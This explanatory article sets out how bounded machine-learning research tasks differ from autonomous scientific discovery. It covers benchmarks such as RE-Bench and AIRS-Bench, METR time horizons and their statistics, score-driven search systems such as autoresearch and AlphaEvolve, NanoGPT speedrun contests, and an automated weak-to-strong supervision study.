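# Why winning a bounded machine-learning research task is different from autonomous scientific discovery

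## Bounded research tasks and what scientific discovery adds

Machine-learning research is the search for better ways to build and train AI systems, and AI now does a growing part of it. Two assignments from 2026 show how much this work can vary. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a program run faster with the help of an AI model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which AI models worked alone. They had to develop a new technique for training language models, and it had to score better than a strong existing technique.

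Speeding up a program and finding a better training technique are both AI research in the ordinary sense. But someone speeding up a program knows from the start what counts as success, and can check each change by running the program again. Someone looking for a better training technique first needs an idea of what is wrong with the present ones, and may spend weeks on an idea that doesn't work. Skill at the first kind of work is some evidence of skill at the second, though how much is disputed.

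### Some vocabulary

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers. The computer feeds text to the model, measures how badly the model predicted it, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many times. Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, uses enormous amounts of general text. Post-training covers what comes after, such as rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics problems. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as medical letters. Participants in the METR study had to cut the runtime of a fine-tuning script, which is the time it takes from start to finish.

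Training runs on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. Owen and Bye gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one GPU running for 125 days or a hundred running for 30 hours. Nearly every machine-learning experiment uses GPU time, so such a budget limits how many ideas a researcher can try. A baseline is the existing method that a new one has to beat. The choice of baseline matters because almost any new method looks like progress compared with a weak one.

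An agent is an AI model that works through many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a computer, without a person directing each step. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent asked to speed up a script will typically read the code, change a few lines, run the script, check how long it took and try again. In the METR study, people worked with the models, but an agent could do the same job alone.

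### The five fixed parts of a bounded task

A research task is bounded when someone other than the solver fixes the goal, the starting solution, the permitted actions, the budget and the scorer before the work begins. The solver may be a person, an agent or both together.

In the METR study, the goal was a shorter runtime and the starting solution was the script participants received. A working starting solution helps more than it may seem to, because the solver doesn't have to build one and can compare every change against it. The permitted actions are whatever the solver may alter or consult. Owen and Bye, for example, cut their agents off from the internet. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list many evaluations of this type, including MLS-Bench, in which agents try to improve machine-learning methods but can edit only a narrow part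 of the code. The budget may consist of human hours, computer time, money or some mixture. The scorer is a program that turns a submission into a number without human judgment, and for a script that has to run faster, it needs to do little more than time the run.

Changing any one of the five parts changes the task, even if the name stays the same. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and several organisations have turned it into a test for agents. Prime Intellect, an AI company, used a version focused on the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the model's parameters during training, and allowed runs of up to eight days on eight H200 chips. OpenAI says it uses another track of the competition, with a single H100 chip for less than a day. An agent that does well in eight days may do poorly in less than one, so scores from the two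 versions are not comparable.

A bounded task can still be large. OpenRSI, an open research community, is building tasks from well-known model-development projects, each with a human recipe as the starting point and a fixed scorer. One of its pretraining tasks has a budget of 18,432 H100-hours per run, equivalent to running 768 of these chips for a full day, and few university groups could afford even one run.

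Kirgis and colleagues point out that scoring such tasks automatically makes evaluation objective, repeatable and cheap to scale. It also lets the solver hill-climb, which means making a change, keeping it if the score improves, and repeating. Machine learning suits this way of working better than most sciences do. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, observes that automation has advanced fastest in the computational and formal sciences, where a computer can read the results, replay them and check them easily. Biologists, by contrast, often have to wait for cells to grow. The drawback of automatic scoring is that it covers less, because it reduces success to measures that somebody chose beforehand.

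### The steps of a research project

There is no agreed list of the steps in research. *AutoResearch AI* divides the work into five stages, from reading the literature to reporting the findings. Epoch AI's taxonomy of the work at a leading AI company has six categories and more than sixty tasks. Seven steps are enough to compare the two assignments. Suppose a team notices that its language model has become worse at arithmetic after fine-tuning on customer-service conversations.

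1. Choosing a question. The team might ask why this happens, how to prevent it, or whether anybody should care. Each choice uses up months that could have gone to something else.
2. Forming a hypothesis. Perhaps the conversations contain hardly any numbers, and the new training overwrites parameters on which arithmetic depends.
3. Designing a test. The team could fine-tune two copies of the model, mix some arithmetic into the data for one of them, and compare. It has to decide how many repetitions would rule out luck, and what result would count against the hypothesis.
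4. Running it. Someone writes the code, obtains the GPUs and deals with the crashes.
5. Interpreting the result. The copy that saw arithmetic scores higher. Either the old ability survived, or the model has simply practised on questions that resemble the exam.
6. Changing course or stopping. If the effect vanishes in a larger model, the team must choose between repairing the idea, dropping it, and admitting that the question was a poor one.
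7. Convincing others. People who took no part in the work need enough detail to check it, and a reason to bother.

In real projects, a team that gets a strange result at the fifth step often goes back to the first, and the question in its published paper may not be the one it started with.

The table shows who supplies each step in the two assignments. "Testers" are the people who set the assignment.

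| Step | Speed up a fine-tuning script | Develop a better training technique |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Testers | Testers choose the area and the aim |
| Forming a hypothesis | Participant with AI model | Agent |
| Designing a test | Testers, who measure runtime | Testers set the baseline and final measures; the agent plans its own experiments |
| Running it | Participant with AI model | Agent |
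| Interpreting the result | The runtime settles most of it | Agent; testers check afterwards |
| Changing course or stopping | Participant with AI model, within eight hours | Agent, within 3,000 GPU-hours |
| Convincing others | Hardly necessary once the runtime has fallen | Agent writes the account; testers judge it |

Bounded tasks still leave room for ingenuity. An engineer who guesses which part of a program wastes the most time is forming a hypothesis, and good engineers make better guesses. But a wrong guess does little harm, because the engineer will see the mistake on the next run.

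The agent has far more to do in the right-hand column, but the testers still chose post-training as the area, supplied the baseline and decided which measures would count. They also knew that a better technique existed, because Owen and Bye built the test around a recent paper by human researchers that the agents had not seen, and compared the agents' gains with the paper's. A scientist starting a project has no such assurance, since the question may turn out to have no good answer. The assignment therefore falls between a bounded task and autonomous scientific discovery, in which a system chooses the question, the method and the test of success itself, and produces new, correct and worthwhile knowledge.

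Kirgis and colleagues argue that agents cannot use hill-climbing to choose candidate hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognise that an approach has failed. Hill-climbing needs a score to improve, and these decisions determine which score is worth measuring. A second AI model could grade the hypotheses to provide the missing score, and some benchmarks do use AI models as graders in this way. The grader must then be able to tell a promising idea from a merely plausible one.

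### Difficulty, novelty and autonomy

Reports of AI successes in research often confuse difficulty, novelty and autonomy. A problem is difficult if it takes great skill or effort to solve. A result is novel if nobody had found it before. Autonomy depends on who made the decisions along the way. Any of the three can occur without the others.

Proving a mathematical conjecture that specialists have failed to prove for forty years would be difficult and new, but it is still a bounded task. A mathematician chose the statement, and a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, can determine whether a proposed proof holds. An agent that proved the conjecture would have done something remarkable, but other people would have supplied the question and the test of success. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a similar case. *AutoResearch AI* cites it as a system that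 transformed an important scientific task while working on a narrow and well-specified problem.

An agent can also work autonomously without discovering anything new. Given many GPU-hours and no instructions, it might choose its own question, design and run the experiments, and report that larger language models predict text better than smaller ones. No human would have made any of the decisions, but the work would be easy, and the field has known the answer for years.

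A result can be new to the solver but already known to others. Owen and Bye asked for a technique that was novel to the agents. If an agent had reinvented the method in the hidden paper, it would have shown real inventive ability but added nothing to human knowledge. Using a problem with a known solution is convenient for a test because the examiners already have a good answer.

*AutoResearch AI* proposes a scale of autonomy from L0 to L4. At L0 people do everything. At L1 they lead, and AI helps with jobs such as searching the literature or drafting. At L2 AI carries out substantial parts of the work, while people verify the results and decide what to accept. At L3 AI coordinates most of the project, and people step in when something goes wrong. At L4 people are no longer needed for the ordinary course of research, though institutions may still oversee and audit it. A system's level depends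 on who controls, executes, validates and answers for the work, not on how many steps the system strings together. The survey puts The AI Scientist, which generates ideas, runs experiments and drafts papers, at L2 because human researchers still have to judge whether its output is valid and new. This rule is cautious, and a developer might object that it gives no credit for breadth, but it guards against the common mistake of assuming that a system that produces a complete paper has also judged the paper's validity and novelty.

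### Why the distinction matters

If AI systems could do the research that improves AI systems, each generation might help to produce the next one sooner. Researchers call this old idea recursive self-improvement. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) explains that forecasters care about it because automating the tasks of AI research could drastically accelerate AI progress. The researchers interviewed disagreed substantially about when that would happen. By the start of 2026, the leading companies were using AI in their research process, and *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers take this as a sign that fully automated research and development is on its way.

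Whether success on bounded tasks supports such forecasts depends on how much of the work at the frontier is open-ended research and how much is hill-climbing on well-specified objectives. Nobody outside the companies knows this well, and Kirgis and colleagues concede that they cannot tell. If progress comes mostly from thousands of small, measurable improvements, agents that excel at bounded tasks could speed it up greatly while people go on choosing the questions. They would help less if progress depends on occasional new ideas. The improvements also may not carry over. Prime Intellect, which likes the speedrun as a test, has no strong conviction that methods from it would work at larger scale or be useful in real model training.

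Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws a similar distinction in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable systems. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. Either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. Anthropic cautions in the policy that doubling the pace of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

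These two routes require different evidence. To replace the whole research staff, AI would have to carry out all seven steps. The pace might double while people still chose the questions and judged the answers, provided that AI did enough of the rest. Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold by the second route, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called that judgment uncertain.

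Outside evaluators face the same problem of inference. METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, would dramatically accelerate AI research at the company, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Part of its evidence came from five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a set of exercises in conceptual argument. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, those whose results a program can check. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

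## How a bounded task is scored and compared with human experts

A score is hard to interpret on its own. An agent that cuts a script's runtime to 150 seconds may have done something brilliant, or it may have missed a fix that most engineers would find within an hour. Evaluators can get a basis for comparison by giving skilled people the same script and the same amount of time.

In 2024, METR compared AI models with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning tasks. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *RE-Bench*, a paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The models they tested, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, and so are the results. The method is less dated, and METR has kept using the tasks in its later measurements.

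| RE-Bench environment | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script run faster |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a faster version of a small program that runs on a GPU |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model after someone has scrambled the numbers that represent its words |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one |
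| Restricted Architecture (Masked Language Model) | Build a model that fills in missing words, without some of the usual mathematical operations |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer questions |
| Scaffolding for Rust CodeContest | Write a scaffold that helps an existing model solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust |

People and agents worked under the same conditions. Each had a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 GPUs, and a way to check the score while working.

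### From a raw result to a score

Nobody can sensibly average seconds with percentages of problems solved, so RE-Bench puts all seven results on one scale. The starting solution gets 0. A reference solution, which is a strong answer that the benchmark's makers prepared, gets 1. Other results fall in proportion:

normalised score = (solver's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

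Suppose the starting script takes 300 seconds, the reference takes 100, and a solver gets the time down to 150. The score is (150 − 300) / (100 − 300), or 0.75, because the solver saved three quarters as much time as the reference did. Scores can go above 1 because the reference is a good solution but not the best possible one. A solver who reached 75 seconds would score 1.125.

Scores on this scale depend on the raw measure used. If the scorer used the logarithm of the runtime, so that every halving counted equally, the solver at 150 seconds would score 0.63 instead of 0.75 for the same script. Neither score is more correct, but twice the score doesn't mean the program runs twice as fast, and redefining the measure can change the ratio between two solvers' scores.

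### How the experts and the agents did

Wijk and colleagues report that 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, of which 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. These figures are partly a check on the tasks. If nearly everyone had scored zero, the tasks might have been impossible or broken, and if nearly everyone had matched the reference, it would have been hard to distinguish good solvers from very good ones.

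Whether agents or experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

In 2024, someone could have cited only the first of these results to claim that AI had overtaken human researchers, or only the last to claim the opposite. The agents produced new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, which helps a great deal when time is short. Most of those solutions scored close to zero, but a few were excellent. On the kernel task, Wijk and colleagues found that o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each produced a solution that beat the solutions of all nine human experts who had tried it. The experts made better use of extra hours than the agents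 did.

### Many attempts or one long project

The 32-hour comparison rests on best-of-k, the best result among k separate attempts. If each attempt has probability p of reaching some target, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of them reaches it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. With p = 0.1 and k = 10, it is about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. A solver that fails nine times out of ten can therefore look fairly dependable if it gets ten tries and only the best one counts.

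This matters when people and agents are compared by total hours, because they can divide those hours differently. Experts could use 32 hours for four eight-hour attempts. In RE-Bench overall, 24% of expert attempts matched the reference. If each of the four attempts had that chance, at least one would match it 67% of the time. An agent could use the same 32 hours for 64 half-hour runs, and each run would need only a 1.7% chance of success to give the agent the same 67% chance overall.

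Such calculations overstate the solver's chances when the odds vary from task to task. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the others has an average success rate of 10%, as in the first example. With ten attempts per task, it would solve only about 45% of them, because extra attempts don't help with tasks it cannot do.

Four eight-hour attempts are also not equivalent to one 32-hour project. Every attempt begins again from the starting solution, without what the previous expert learned. Someone with 32 hours for a single attempt could build a better measuring tool on the first day and use it for the remaining three. On the other hand, four people bring different ideas, whereas one person could spend the whole project stuck on a bad one. RE-Bench therefore doesn't show what a single expert would have done with 32 hours. METR makes the same distinction about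 task length in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Best-of-k also requires a scorer. A scorer can pick the fastest of 64 scripts in minutes, but not the best of 64 research proposals.

### What follows from losing, and from winning

Wijk and colleagues wanted early warning of AI that could take over AI research. They reason that expert researchers do work like this, so an agent able to replace them should be able to do it too. If the agent performs much worse than the experts under equal conditions and with equal resources, it probably cannot automate their research.

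An hour of an agent's output costs much less than an hour of an expert's time, so comparing them over equal hours does not compare them on equal budgets. An employer could pay for many more agent runs than RE-Bench allowed, and an agent that loses with the same number of hours might still win with the same amount of money. A poorly designed scaffold can also hold back a capable model, so a loss is good evidence about the model's ability only if the testers have made a serious effort to get the best out of the agent.

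An agent that beats the experts on these tasks can't necessarily replace them. Similarly, someone who fails the written part of a driving test is probably not ready to drive a taxi, but passing it isn't enough to show that they are. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are smaller than real research engineering, with clearer objectives and quicker feedback. In the scaling-law task, for instance, somebody has already decided that the question is worth asking and that small training runs can answer it.

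Winning still removes one reason to think automation is far off, and it is direct evidence of how AI performs on the part of a researcher's work that resembles RE-Bench.

### Beating the published best

Hiring experts for eight hours at a time is expensive. A cheaper standard of comparison is the best result that human researchers have published, known as the state of the art. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard for 20 tasks drawn from 17 machine-learning papers, on subjects including language, molecules and time series.

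Each task consists of a problem, a dataset and a measure of success. In one task, the problem is to judge how similar two pieces of text are, the dataset is a collection called SICK, and the measure is how closely the model's ranking agrees with the correct one. The agent gets no starting code and has to write a program that trains a model. In most tasks, that model then answers a set of test questions. The scorer compares these answers with the correct ones, and the testers compare the resulting score with the best published result.

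The makers began with about 100 candidate tasks. For each, they looked up the record in the cited paper, confirmed that the paper had used the same measure and data split, and replaced the record if they found a better one. Without these checks, an agent might be credited with beating a record that somebody else had already broken.

AIRS-Bench normalises its scores too, but with different endpoints. The best published human result gets 1, and the weakest valid solution gets 0. A score of 0.5 therefore isn't equivalent to 0.5 on RE-Bench, where 0 means no improvement on a working solution that the solver is given at the start.

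Agents beat the best published result on four of the 20 tasks and fell short on the other 16. Even on those four, they scored below the theoretical maximum. The models included GPT-4o, o3-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, all well behind the best models of late 2026, so the 16 losses are now weaker evidence of what agents can do than the four wins are.

Beating a published record is different from beating an expert in direct competition. The researchers who set the record may have had months to work on it, which would make it hard to beat. But they may have cared mainly about another question and reported the number in passing, or the field may have lost interest in the dataset before anyone tried hard to improve the result. Lupidi and colleagues also mention that models may have memorised solutions from the internet during training, and that a narrow win may be luck because machine-learning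 results are noisy.

AIRS-Bench leaves more to the agent than RE-Bench does, notably by providing no starting code. The agent must come up with an approach, carry it out, analyse the results and refine it, so the AIRS-Bench paper describes the benchmark as a test of an agent's capacity to work as an autonomous research scientist. That description goes too far, because the testers still choose the question and decide what counts as a good answer.

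### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is easy to track from one year to the next, unlike scores on RE-Bench and AIRS-Bench, which each cover a few tasks. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent usually takes much less time than that.

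To find the horizon, METR runs an agent six times on each task in a large collection and fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the successes and failures. One can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. Take h as 12 hours and, to keep the arithmetic simple, b as 1. The agent then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of three hours. For 98% success, the tasks must be no longer than about 15 minutes.

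That last figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a manager can't hand an agent with a 12-hour horizon every task shorter than 12 hours. METR (2026) points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because errors have serious consequences or are hard to spot. It adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

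The human times come mostly from contractors, who average about five years' experience and attempt the tasks under much the same conditions as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. The contractors are skilled but new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the code well might need far less time.

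A model with an average success rate of 50% can also have very different success rates on individual tasks. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped mainly with the tasks that had mixed results.

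### The latest horizons and how far to trust them

By early 2026, METR had few long tasks left that agents failed, which made the agents' time horizons hard to estimate. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR began to warn that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

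In a METR update published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) judge that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new collection includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as some that call for judgment, on which the models did less well. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information for the findings that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

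Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. If a working week means 40 hours, the models reached that upper figure more than a month before the end of the year.

The rate of growth deserves more trust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler, tests both. METR's standard analysis treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from a handful of people or from an estimate. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling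 time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The contrast arises because, if all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor too, and the ratio between this year's model and last year's stays the same. A factor of 2.3 in either direction would change a 40-hour horizon to 17 or 92 hours. But at the current rate of growth, that is little more than four months of progress, so it affects a forecast less than one might expect.

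Ignoring failed human attempts is another source of error. If one contractor finishes a task in three hours and three others give up, the standard method records three hours, which understates the task's difficulty. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Another bias could alter the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for it without more data from METR. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the horizons of recent models would be too low compared with those of older ones.

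The statistical model also adds some uncertainty. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, he found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises about as the standard method assumes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This affects the interpretation of past progress more than the current rate, because the leading models passed the 30-minute mark some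 time ago.

A more basic objection is that all of these tasks are unusually tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam derived the benchmark horizons from a different index of AI capability, and because some real requests are impossible to fulfil, which lowers the success rate. These problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. METR's own follow-up work also supports this objection, since agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

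## How agents win by searching against a score

Most records that agents have set in machine-learning research come from hill-climbing. The agent changes a program, keeps the change only if the score improves, and repeats the process, often hundreds of times.

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) shows the procedure in close to its simplest form. An agent gets one GPU and a file containing a small language model and its training code. It may change anything in that file, but it may not change a second file, which prepares the data and measures how well the trained model predicts text it has not seen. A person writes the agent's instructions in plain English in a third file and can then leave the agent to work unattended.

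```
best = starting program
best_score = score of best after five minutes of training
repeat until someone stops the loop:
    candidate = best, with a change proposed by the agent
    new_score = score of candidate after five minutes of training
    if new_score is better than best_score:
        best, best_score = candidate, new_score    (keep)
    otherwise:
        go back to best                            (discard)
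```

Every training run lasts five minutes whatever the agent changes, so larger and smaller models can be compared on equal terms. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night. *autoresearch* scores the model in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes a series of 126 experiments that lowered this score by about 3%. According to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026), agents found about 20 improvements in two days. Together these cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some fixed oversights, such as a missing scaling factor in the part of the model that relates words to each other.

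*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a more elaborate system from Google DeepMind. Karpathy's loop keeps only the current best program, while AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores, because a slightly worse program may turn out to be a better starting point for the next improvement.

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = programs sampled from the database
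    candidate = parent, with a change proposed by a language model
                that has seen the examples and their scores
    result = scores of candidate on the user's tests
    add candidate and result to the database
```

The user supplies the tests and a first program, which can be crude. The tests can run in stages, so that a faulty program fails a quick test before it reaches one that takes hours. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

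In mathematics, the program that AlphaEvolve improves is often itself a search program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that this saves compute because the language model, which takes a lot of compute to run, only has to write a good search procedure. Ordinary processors can then run that procedure on a great many candidates, using little compute for each.

### Why weak guesses add up

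An agent that tries a hundred changes a night can make progress even if most of them fail. Suppose one change in 20 shortens training by 1% and the others do nothing or make it slower. The agent finds five improvements overnight, which together cut training time by about 5%. An engineer whose guesses are right half the time would need only ten tries to find as many. But the agent's 90 extra tries take seven and a half hours on one GPU, which costs less than $25 at about $3 an hour, the price given in *nanochat*, Karpathy's project for training small chat models.

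Without a score, the same agent would be nearly useless. It would have to either keep all 100 changes, including the 95 that are worthless or harmful, or choose among them with the same judgment that produced them.

Real searches are about as wasteful as this example. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded 121 runs of 100 search rounds each, using four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The path from the starting program to the best one was typically six edits long on mathematical tasks and four on programming-contest problems. Most of the search budget went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program.

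Such waste is practical only if trying things is cheap and quick. If each of Karpathy's experiments took five days instead of five minutes, 100 of them would take well over a year. Novikov and colleagues accept that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) observes that complex biology, clinical medicine, ecology and social science often have no cheap, clear and low-noise way to evaluate a candidate. An agent can still propose a hundred explanations for the decline of a fish population, but if testing each one takes two summers of fieldwork, somebody has to choose one or two in advance, and having the rest hardly helps.

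Even in fields that suit the method, a good scorer may take a lot of work to build. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it toward valid solutions. A count of the search's GPU-hours leaves out this work.

### The NanoGPT contests

In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported on 153 runs by 18 models in its optimizer version of the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents had to train a model with 124 million parameters until its prediction error on unseen text fell to 3.28, in as few training steps as possible. They started from a well-tuned script that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

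| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. Two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so the ten-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too small to rank them. Prime Intellect also usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so most entries show the best of several runs. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps after 24 hours and built most of its lead over the following week.

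Comparing the agents with people is harder still. The human record came from a community whose members could read papers and build on one another's scripts, while the agents had no internet access and only days to work. But the agents were told that a better method existed. Kirgis and colleagues list an earlier Prime Intellect contest in which agents did exceed the human baseline. In its previous experiments, the company found that agents struggled to produce new ideas, and it suspected that they had focused too much on changes people had already submitted. Cutting off internet access was meant to prevent that.

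The models mostly thought of the same improvements, but the better ones tested them more carefully. Weaker models gave up on an idea after a single run, or took their own programming errors as evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments, and after adopting a change they checked whether the earlier ones still helped. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that improved the score, it began testing pairs of changes that worsened the score separately but improved it together. The simple loop can't find such pairs because it discards the first change before trying the second.

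In July 2026, METR (2026) reported its own contest on the version of the speedrun that counts seconds instead of steps. It gave six models up to $10,000 each, including GPU time, and five days to improve on a script that trained in 85.56 seconds. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made real improvements of about 1.5% and 1%. METR also interviewed two prolific contributors to estimate what human improvements cost. Their answers implied that each 1% took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4%.

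This comparison depends heavily on its assumptions. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the agents' costs, partly because METR's setup gave them unrestricted use of 32 GPUs. The human estimate leaves out most of the time people spent reading and discussing ideas. If a 1% gain really costs $10,000 in human work, Opus 4.8 comes out ahead. METR also found that the agents' progress slowed as spending rose. It explains that if an agent can find only some of the possible improvements, running it a second time won't double the gains.

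### Fable 5 and the CIFAR record

In a third contest, competitors try to train a program as fast as possible, on one A100 chip, to sort the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories with 94% accuracy. The standing record was 1.98 seconds. It came from Hiverge, a company that builds research agents, so it may not have been a human achievement.

Evaluators gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each, with 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. Fable 5 reached 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%. Its main idea was to train first on pictures shrunk to 24×24 pixels, then on 28×28, and on the full 32×32 only towards the end. Small pictures hold less information, so training needs a few more passes, but each early pass takes much less computation.

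Neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 could improve on the record. The evaluators then let them start from an older solution that took 2.59 seconds, and both improved on it mostly by shortening the training schedule. Opus 4.8 had listed training on smaller images among its ideas but never tried it, because it wrongly treated the existing solution as already doing so.

### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

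The widest reported margin over people comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. It addresses an AI safety problem: people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study this by using a weak model in place of the human supervisor. The weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the stronger model to do as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

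Wen and colleagues measured the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. The experiment used two small open models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the main task was to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer.

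Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, with a forum for sharing findings. After five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, they reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with the human result of 0.23.

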